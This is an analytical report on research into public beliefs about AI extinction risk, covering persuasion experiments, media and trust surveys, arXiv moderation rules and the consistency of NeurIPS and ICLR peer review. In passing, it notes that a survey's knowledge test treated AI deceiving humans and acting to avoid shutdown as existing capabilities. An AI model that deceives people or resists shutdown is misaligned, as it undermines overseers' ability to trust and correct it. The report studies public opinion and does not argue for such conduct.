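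In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the audience's answers to questionnaires completed before and after the event. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

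The people who knew least about the subject moved furthest. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

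Confidence rose as well, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest gain, 0.80, among those with little familiarity. In Brodeur's experiment, however, short texts made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by four or five points out of 100. Listening to a fluent speaker for an hour may leave people more confident than reading a paragraph of unfamiliar figures, although feeling informed is not quite the same as feeling confident.

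The newcomers' extra confidence was an improvement only if their new estimates are more accurate, which nobody can check yet. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for a similar question. By that imperfect standard, the newcomers moved in the wrong direction. The ten self-described experts moved slightly towards the researchers, but only two changed their answers, which is too few to establish a pattern.

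The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for a general tendency to move up over an equal chance of moving either way. This is strong evidence that the answers moved, but it doesn't show why they moved or whether Soares is right.

The study had no control group, and one author was the speaker at the event while the other moderated. Attendance was voluntary, half the audience did not complete both questionnaires, and people who have just heard an argument may feel they should say it moved them, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who found many new ideas in the talk might therefore have understated their earlier knowledge, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

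The study can't isolate the effect of Harvard's name either. People knew where they were when they filled in the first questionnaire, so if the venue made the subject seem more serious, the 50.5% already includes some of that effect. The study also can't show how much less persuasive the same talk would have been at a less prestigious venue. The topic probably influenced who attended more than the university did. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

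### News items about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, used the same before-and-after method on news coverage. In December 2022 it showed articles and videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

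One of the most effective items was a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking. When the Observatory published its results online, one commenter attributed the clip's effect to Hawking's scientific reputation. Another instead credited James Barrat, a writer on AI who speaks very smoothly in the same clip. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because everyone in that group saw both men.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans. It asked people to rank three events that could cause human extinction, and counted how many ranked AI higher, or added it to their list, after seeing the item. It also asked them to estimate the probability of extinction from AI and rate their concern from 0 to 10.

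| Item | People with some trust in the outlet | Ranked AI higher or added it | Change in probability (points) | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | over 80% | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN | over 80% | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | over 80% | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | over 80% | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | over 80% | 30–48% | about +4 | +1.3 |
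| Fox News video | 62% | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |
| Fox News article | 55% | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets have more impact. The figures for concern fit that conclusion fairly well, but those for probability don't. Two articles in Time moved probability estimates by 11 points and 4 points, and the Fox News video moved them as much as The Economist did. The Economist's lead on the ranking measure is also tiny, at 26 of 50 people (52%) against 24 of 50 (48%).

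The seven items differed in author, argument, length and format as well as in outlet. The Observatory noticed that longer articles tended to have more effect. CNBC, CNN and Time also featured well-known people or university professors, so an apparent effect of trust in the outlet could easily have come from trust in those people, or from something other than trust. Even a real Fox News effect might not hold for other audiences. One commenter pointed out that users of Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, lean heavily Democratic.

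The size of the changes is hard to interpret because none of the groups saw an unrelated article. Someone who has just read about AI causing extinction, and is then asked again to name possible causes of extinction, can guess what the researchers are studying.

### How the question changes the answer

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested written arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in one main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was only 1.3 points.

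Ten of the eleven arguments were real, such as one comparing AI to a second intelligent species that would come to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. The eleventh was a decoy, which Grace and Young introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. The decoy still raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling. Some of them may have meant that it was a good argument about music, as a commenter suggested. If so, "compelling" is a poor measure of whether an argument about extinction persuaded them.

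The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young's explanation is that the "under 1%" and "1–5%" buttons made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. A before-and-after study would count some of these accidental changes as changes of mind.

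This is a reason to be careful with the Harvard figures. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%. Before the talk, the median fell in the middle range, 40–60%, which people with no firm opinion may well choose because it is in the middle. Participants in the AI Impacts polls gave a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, and some of the gap between them and the Harvard audience may come from the answer options rather than from different views. Only the Harvard question included the assumption of unimpeded development, which could also have raised the answers.

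Objections had an even larger effect. In the first poll, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When they removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose on average. The Harvard audience also heard objections but became more worried, possibly because Soares could answer each one on the spot, while the counterarguments in the poll went unanswered. Podcast guests and lecturers usually get the last word, while in newspaper articles a critic often does.

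The argument from expert opinion did worst of all the eleven, below even the decoy. This could mean that people do not defer to experts on AI risk, but it could equally mean that they do. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the argument gives the typical expert's estimate as, for example, 0.4% to 5%, while the average participant started at 24%. If someone at 24% gave an expert figure of 5% a weight of one tenth, their estimate would fall to about 22%. Several readers of the post also suggested that participants may have moved towards the experts' number.

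With about 45 people per argument, the ranking could also be partly luck. An experiment on climate change provides better evidence that citing experts persuades people less than explaining their work. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, gave Americans an article about future flooding in Miami. They accepted its claims slightly more when it explained how scientists measure and predict sea levels than when it listed the experts and institutions that agreed. The difference was 0.20 points on a seven-point scale, and it disappeared among people with high trust in scientists. Explaining the method may be harder for AI takeover, because no instrument measures that risk the way a tide gauge measures sea level.

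### Topic compared with source

People who want the public to worry about AI can change a message's subject as well as its source. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six topics, would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

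Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers also varied the approach, using concrete risks in some messages and stories or appeals to consensus in others, but this mattered less than the topic. On jobs and children, concrete risks worked better than appeals to consensus, the study's closest equivalent to citing a source.

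These scores are relative, so they show that people preferred a message about jobs to one about extinction, but not that either changed anyone's beliefs. A person could think extinction quite likely and still see no point in a petition. Three messages per topic is also a small sample. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and think jobs and children are the way to do it. Their results support that as a campaign tactic, but the study did not measure whether people's sense of the risks became more accurate.

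Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi measured concern more directly in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some people read headlines about catastrophic risks, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential risk narratives did not distract people from AI's immediate harms, so coverage of a takeover forecast need not make readers care less about biased software. However, the experiments compared topics and left open whether it matters who raises them.

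These studies don't allow a comparison of the sizes of topic and source effects, because scores from repeated choices can't be converted into points of belief. Brodeur's experiment comes closest, since it varied both content and source for the same readers. The gap between good and bad news was about 0.9 standard deviations, judging by the published standard errors, and the gap between scientists and the news as sources was under 0.05. But the content differed in its conclusion as well as its topic, and most sources differ more than a study and a news report about it.

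### The experiments still to do

None of these studies randomised who made a claim about AI catastrophe, so they can't show whether a forecast of takeover becomes more believable when a Nobel laureate makes it, a university hosts it or a respected newspaper prints it. They also didn't compare an AI company's warning with the same warning from an academic, although readers have different reasons to discount each.

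One reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* wanted to know what would happen if the argument from expert opinion named Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Elon Musk, with LeCun for comparison. Famous people make different claims, so a researcher who changes the name usually has to change the message or lie about who said it. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing every group the same sentence, the Statement on AI Risk, and truthfully telling one group that Hinton signed it, another that the head of an AI company did, and a third that a little-known researcher did.

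Researchers could test the effect of a venue just as simply, by showing people the recording of the Harvard talk and randomly assigning whether they see the university's name. To test whether people defer to expert numbers, researchers could tell one group that the median estimate of the risk in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, and another that the mean was 16.2%, both of which are true. If people defer, the second group should give higher estimates.

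These experiments would need many more participants than most of the studies described above. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group, by Brodeur's calculation, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 1,600. It would also help to question the same people again after four weeks, because the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared by then in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

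## Surveys of where people hear about AI and whom they trust

In an experiment, the researcher decides which source a participant sees. Outside the laboratory, that depends on people's news habits, and a credential can't influence someone who never sees it. Many AI risk claims first appear in preprints, talks and podcasts, but surveys suggest that most people hear about AI elsewhere, often after someone has retold the original claim.

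Fathom (2025), an AI policy organisation, surveyed 2,036 people in the United States in late summer 2025. Respondents reported seeing, reading or hearing more about AI than about health-care costs or Social Security.

### Where people get their information

The most direct evidence comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted by the polling firm Bryson Gillette in autumn 2025 and published by the Future of Life Institute. Respondents' top sources of information on AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. Those who did best on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news, while everyone else relied mainly on social media and traditional news.

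The ranking of sources for general news depends on the survey question. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 56% of Americans used social media for news, compared with 45% each for television and news websites. The Media Insight Project (2026) asked Americans in February how often they used each source, and found that 47% get news from television at least once a day, 41% from news sites and apps, and 13% from podcasts. It counted sport, traffic and weather as news, which probably raised television's figure. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, asked 2,954 Americans about political information and found traditional news still ahead of social media and chatbots.

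These categories also overlap. "Social media" describes where a person saw a claim, not who made it. A clip of Christiano's Toronto lecture, a newspaper's post about the lecture and a stranger's joke about it would all count as social media. The surveys therefore can't show how many of the claims people encounter began in a talk or a preprint. They do suggest that few people encounter these claims directly in talks or preprints. Most US adults can't say what a preprint is, so probably few read AI papers on arXiv.

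This matters for venue prestige because most readers learn the original venue's name only if somebody passes it on. A two-sentence post has room for "Nobel Prize winner" but probably not for "in a paper that nobody has reviewed yet". The reader then judges the claim by the signals that were passed on and any new ones, such as the name of the person who shared it.

### Podcasts, creators and chatbots

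In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 32% of US adults got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020 (Coleman 2025, *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*). Only 10% did so often, and 6% preferred podcasts to every other source of news. Among adults under 50, 39% got news from podcasts at least sometimes, compared with 24% of those 50 and older.

Pew also asked people who get news from podcasts how far they trust it compared with news from other sources.

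| Podcast news listeners | Trust it more | About the same | Trust it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 53% | 23% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 31% | 50% | 18% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 15% | 56% | 28% |

The overall split is even because Republicans lean toward "more" and Democrats toward "less", although the two groups are about equally likely to get news from podcasts. The question asks people to compare podcasts with other news, so the answers don't show which party trusts podcasts more. For example, a Republican who believes three in ten ordinary news reports and four in ten podcast reports would answer "more", while a Democrat who believes six in ten and five in ten would answer "less", even though the Democrat is more likely to believe the podcast.

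People who trust a podcast more than "other news" may still not trust it much, because trust in news is low overall. The Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) reports that 25% trust news overall, down five points from the previous year and the lowest since its surveys began tracking trust in 2015. Trust in Fox News and CBS News fell ten points each. The most trusted brands are local television stations and local or regional newspapers, which are probably not where most people read about AI takeover.

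Online creators publish mainly through social and video networks and have some influence on public debate. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) puts their weekly reach at 27% across 48 countries and territories. People widely find them more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional news, but often less trustworthy and less impartial. In the United States, 15% say creators meet most or all of their news needs, and only 3% rely on creators alone. Americans who depend heavily on creators are three times as likely as the general population to consider them more trustworthy than mainstream media.

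Creators mostly explain or comment on news that others have broken, so a creator discussing a forecast of AI takeover could be two or three steps away from the person who made it. This doesn't necessarily make the claim less accurate, since a careful explainer may correct a newspaper's mistake. But an audience that trusts the explainer is relying on someone who is probably also relying on other people's judgment.

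Chatbots are a smaller but growing channel for news. The *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that the share of people using AI to get news across six countries rose from 3% to 6% in a year. In 2026, the Reuters Institute's larger international survey found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

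Measured trust in chatbots depends on whom pollsters ask. The Decoder reports that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust that news. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information hardly ever or only some of the time. The first group chose to use chatbots for news, and the people who distrusted them most had presumably avoided them or stopped using them. The same selection raises the trust figure for podcasts, because Pew asked its question about trust only of people who get news from them.

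When a chatbot answers a question about AI risk, the company that built it may be a party to the dispute. The answer may also merge a journal article, a company statement and a blog post into one paragraph. Unless readers open the links, they can't tell how much confidence each sentence deserves.

### Whom people trust for guidance on AI safety

Bryson Gillette also asked people whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. International bodies, independent technology journalists, and AI researchers at universities and at non-profits came near the top. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives a combined figure of 69% for the two groups of researchers and the international bodies, which doesn't mean that a majority trusted any one of the three.

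AI companies and their leaders scored much lower. The Institute also cites an April 2025 Pew finding that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it has an interest in such results, but Pew's figure is consistent with them.

One in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), people who said they knew nothing about it (31%), Republican women (31%) and people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%). The last figure suggests that people don't become worried mainly by listening to a guide they trust, since the most worried would then be the least likely to trust nobody. Perhaps some people worry because they see no one they can rely on, but a survey taken at a single time can't show which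 came first.

People who knew less about AI's capabilities were more favourable to AI companies. The pollsters asked everyone 16 questions about what AI can already do and put the 15% who got seven or fewer right in the lowest group. That group trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and non-profits, and technology companies were its first choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The highest-scoring group preferred international and independent scientific organisations, though 26% of its members trusted nobody on AI safety.

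The least informed readers seem to defer to the speakers with the most to gain, but the connection between knowledge and suspicion of companies is partly built into the test. To score well, a person had to agree that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. Those capabilities feature in warnings about AI risk, so people who had heard and believed the warnings would score higher, and people who had heard mostly from AI companies might score lower. The test also partly builds in the connection between knowledge and fear of extinction, which 79% of high scorers but only 48% of low scorers considered a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

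People who called themselves advanced or expert users of AI, or who worked in the technology industry, were, like the low scorers, more open to a role for the companies. They may have had good experiences with AI products, have a financial interest in the industry, or overestimate their knowledge.

Respondents also read in the questionnaire that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few thought it would follow quickly. As in Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses, citing unnamed experts wasn't enough to make a startling timetable widely accepted. Because every respondent read this statement, the survey can't show whether it had a small effect or none.

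"AI researchers at universities" is also a category, and readers may know few of the people in it. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) cites earlier evidence that many Americans cannot name a living scientist. Geoffrey Hinton is probably better known now than most scientists were then, but readers who have never heard of a researcher must rely on the journalist's description.

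### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

People can prefer one source to the others on a list without trusting it. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on the same 13 points, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They used a panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, with between 1,538 and 1,716 people in each round that covered scientists. AI scientists received lower ratings overall than either other group. The table shows the ratings on some of the points, with higher scores always more favourable.

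| Point rated | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Not cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefiting people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the gap to unintended consequences. AI scientists received their lowest score on this measure, which also showed their largest gap with climate scientists (0.66). But scientists in general also scored poorly on it, and their gap with AI scientists was slightly smaller there (0.52) than on trustworthiness (0.59). The gaps on shared values and personal benefit were about the same size. The public's complaint about AI scientists therefore seems broader than a fear of side effects.

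The difference in competence was only 0.26, half the difference in unintended consequences. People seem to regard AI scientists as fairly capable but doubt their intentions and the results of their work. A prize, a long list of publications or another display of expertise may therefore do little for an AI scientist's credibility, because competence isn't people's main doubt.

These ratings are consistent with the other survey if people trust "AI researchers at universities" only moderately, but more than the few alternatives listed. The wording could also matter, because someone who hears "AI scientists" may picture a technology company's staff, and Walter and colleagues didn't ask about academic and company scientists separately.

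People who give AI scientists a low rating may still accept some of what they say. A reader who expects AI research to have harmful side effects may readily believe an AI scientist's warning, because it fits what they already think, but doubt the same scientist's reassurance. Sperber's account of epistemic vigilance predicts this.

Views of AI scientists were also less partisan than views of scientists in general or climate scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* quotes Walter's conclusion that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet".

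People's media habits did little to predict their views of AI scientists. Ideology and the kinds of outlet people used together explained 49% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 38% for scientists in general, but only 7% for AI scientists in 2025. Some of the media data was out of date, having been collected in March 2023, but this can't account for the contrast because the researchers used the same data for scientists in general. A more likely explanation is that news outlets had not yet settled into opposing positions on AI, so regular viewers of different channels heard much the same mix of views. If outlets do take sides, their names could become much stronger signals, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

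### Respect for science and fear of AI

If people took their view of AI risk from scientists, those who respect science most should see that risk differently from others. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It groups people by how much authority they give science, based on their trust in its findings, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and belief that science and technology benefit society.

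| Respect for science | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports research involving AI | 50.2% | 58.6% | 74.9% |
| Supports federal funding for it | 32.0% | 45.2% | 62.2% |
| Expects AI to be highly beneficial to society | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| Expects AI to be highly risky for society | 52.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

Support for AI research rises steadily with respect for science, but perceived risk does not. Perceived risk is lowest in the middle group, and the groups with the most and least respect for science differ by only 4.5 points. If each group contains about a third of the sample, a gap that small could be due to chance.

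Part of the link with support is almost true by definition, because someone who believes that science and technology benefit society is likely to want more research on a new technology, whatever AI scientists have said about it. The flat result for risk is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. People who respect science may not look to scientists for guidance on AI risk. Or they may hear Hinton and LeCun contradict each other, so that deferring to scientists makes some people more alarmed and others less, leaving the average unchanged.

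A survey could test the second explanation by asking people which scientists they had heard on the subject. Until one does, campaigners who assume that respect for science makes people more receptive to warnings about AI are relying on a connection that doesn't appear in these figures. People who respect science are also the most likely to support the research that the warnings are about.

### Who speaks and who is trusted

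The public may prefer to rely on academics for guidance about AI, but company executives supply more of the commentary. In *Perceptions of AI*, written for the media-monitoring company CARMA, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles about AI that 500 leading news outlets published in the first half of 2026. The accompanying survey asked 6,300 people in 19 countries whom they trust when forming an opinion about AI.

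Chief executives made up 30% of commentators, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22%, and academics 14%. Think tanks and campaign groups, online creators, journalists quoted as commentators, and unions each made up 3% or less. In a summary, Sanchis puts chief executives alone at "almost half", which doesn't match this breakdown, though the two groups of executives together made up 55%.

Survey respondents trusted academics the most, and chief executives were among the least trusted groups. Nearly half trusted journalists. Articles featuring chief executives were the most favourable to AI, and those featuring journalists' own views were the most critical.

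CARMA sells media analysis to companies, and its study ends with advice for public relations staff, so it had a commercial reason to find that executives have a trust problem. An independent study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen gives some support to its findings about who is quoted. They examined British coverage of AI in 2018 and found that about a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. That was before chatbots became popular, and both studies cover all kinds of AI news, including product launches. Academics may well make up a larger share of the sources in stories about extinction or takeover, where there is no product to announce.

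Podcasts don't obviously correct the balance. Sanchis found that AI was becoming a more common subject in the 100 leading podcasts, and that chief executives were using them to present favourable views at length. A long interview gives listeners more of the speaker's reasoning than a quotation does, but it may not include anyone who disagrees.

Executives also issue some of the best-known warnings. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* described a series of them, including predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, suggested that such talk was "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence. Axios also reported the reply that the warnings might be sincere. Either explanation, or both, could be true of a particular executive.

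### Why stated trust may not predict persuasion

Readers in Brodeur's experiment trusted scientists far more than the news media, yet they responded almost identically to the same findings from each. This is a reason to doubt that a professor would be a more persuasive messenger than a chief executive, as these surveys might suggest.

One reason is that surveys measure trust in kinds of people, while readers judge particular statements. Someone who distrusts AI companies may still believe an executive who admits that a model misbehaved in testing, because the admission seems to go against the company's interest. If the executive predicts that AI will soon be immensely powerful, some readers may take it as a confession and others as advertising. Researchers can't infer these reactions from a general rating of trust in chief executives.

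A less trusted group could easily have more influence than a more trusted one simply by being heard more often. Suppose a reader meets 100 comments about AI in the proportions that Sanchis found, with 55 from executives and 14 from academics. Each academic comment would need almost four times the effect of an executive's for the two groups to have the same total influence. Even the extreme contrasts in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, such as Oppenheimer against Pravda, made only about a threefold difference. This calculation is crude, because the tenth repetition of a claim probably adds less than the first and executives don't all argue for the same thing.

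People may also forget who told them a claim, as Hovland and Weiss's readers seemed to within four weeks, whereas a survey question about trust makes them think about the source. Their answers may therefore describe how they think they ought to weigh a claim better than how they weighed it when they first saw it.

Finally, distrust can make a warning more believable. Half of the adults in the Bryson Gillette survey thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A person who doubts that companies will take proper care has a reason to expect harm, whoever gives the warning. Low trust in AI executives and widespread belief in AI risk would then go together, even if no executive had persuaded anyone that AI was dangerous.

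## What moderators, reviewers, journalists and podcast hosts select for

Before a claim about AI reaches the public, someone has usually approved it. That approval is evidence of soundness only if the gatekeeper is more likely to approve sound claims than unsound ones. Most gatekeepers also select for other things, such as novelty, a good story or a well-known guest.

### Moderation at arXiv

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. As well as checking that a submission is a scholarly paper, they can turn away plagiarism or obviously false data, but arXiv tells authors that moderation is not peer review.

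Moderation this loose gives readers little information about the papers that pass it. Suppose moderators reject 1% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio for a paper that passes is then 99/80, or about 1.2, which would raise a reader's confidence that it is sound from 50% to 55%.

In October 2025 arXiv stopped considering computer-science review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). HKUST Library quotes arXiv as saying that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". According to 404 Media, arXiv described many of the review articles as "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but moderators had let them in at their discretion.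 The change did not affect ordinary research papers, including those on AI's effects on society.

The rule matters for AI risk because many arguments about AI takeover appear in position papers. A new position paper in arXiv's computer-science section should now have passed peer review, while the experimental paper listed next to it may not have. A reader who assumes that everything on arXiv is unreviewed would be wrong about the position paper.

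A year later arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The papers from that last month also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

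Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers and delay everyone else's. arXiv had already tightened its rules twice that year. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, whereas before an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

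The cap favours authors who submit less often, whether or not their papers are sound. If Dietterich is right about the most prolific submitters, the cap should raise average quality a little. But the limit applies to whoever uploads the paper, so large collaborations can share the uploading among co-authors, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record.

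### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious AI conferences. In 2014 its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other had accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence recall that the result surprised many researchers, although the two chairs had predicted disagreement rates of 25% and 20%.

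The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report these results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. "Did not accept" includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
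| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were the very best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. When a journalist reports that a paper was one of the few picked for a talk, that is therefore weaker evidence of the paper's quality than it seems.

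Much of the disagreement was probably about importance, novelty or clarity rather than soundness. NeurIPS agreed to publish any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a fatal flaw, and rejected only four for that reason. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Both committees could also have missed errors in the remaining split papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

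Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. In 2021 one set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. The flags covered other ethical concerns as well as dangerous research, but the low overlap suggests that the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a paper has no possible harms.

### Turning an acceptance into a likelihood ratio

When the decisions of the two 2021 committees are pooled, each committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the other accepted and 14.9% of those that the other did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.3, so acceptance is fairly good evidence that another committee would also have accepted the paper.

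But readers want to know whether the paper is sound, and nobody measured that. Suppose that 80% of the papers a second committee would accept are sound, compared with 50% of the rest. Suppose also that once the second committee's decision is known, a paper's soundness doesn't help predict the first committee's decision. Then NeurIPS accepts about 26% of sound papers and 19% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so an acceptance should raise a reader's confidence that the paper is sound from 57% to 65%.

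This is a little unfair to the reviewers, because the second committee makes mistakes too. If instead there are exactly as many deserving papers as places, and the committees err independently, each committee must accept about 68% of deserving papers and 9% of the others to match the 2021 counts. If 80% of deserving papers and 50% of the others are sound, a sound paper is about 1.8 times as likely to be accepted as an unsound one, and acceptance raises confidence that a paper is sound from 57% to 70%.

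The 80% and 50% are invented, and better reviewers would produce a higher ratio. But the calculation shows why an acceptance can be strong evidence that reviewers like a paper but much weaker evidence that its claims are true.

### More papers and machine-written reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, so researchers can estimate how consistent the reviews are without sending papers to two committees. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, and finds no reliable trend over that period.

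Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) are more pessimistic in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. They fitted a model to the scores reviewers gave before seeing the authors' replies, and simulated a conference that accepts 32% of papers. In the table, a paper "belongs" if it is in the top 32% for the quality that reviewers collectively recognise. The likelihood ratios follow from the shares in the third column.

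| ICLR year | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong | Likelihood ratio for belonging | Papers in the top tenth that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 4.4 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 4.1 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 3.9 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 3.8 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 3.0 | 25% |

In the model, two changes to the review process account for 4.7 of the 5.4 points lost since 2026. By early November 2026, the papers submitted for 2027 had about three reviews each, down from nearly four, and reviewers were using a scale with four levels instead of six.

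The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang used final scores, which reviewers give after reading the authors' replies and discussing the paper, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in those. In effect, they disagree about whether discussion makes the scores more accurate or only more alike. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is some evidence that it only makes them more alike, because the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Still, a good reply can correct a reviewer's mistake, and Arbuzov and colleagues have their own replacement system to promote.

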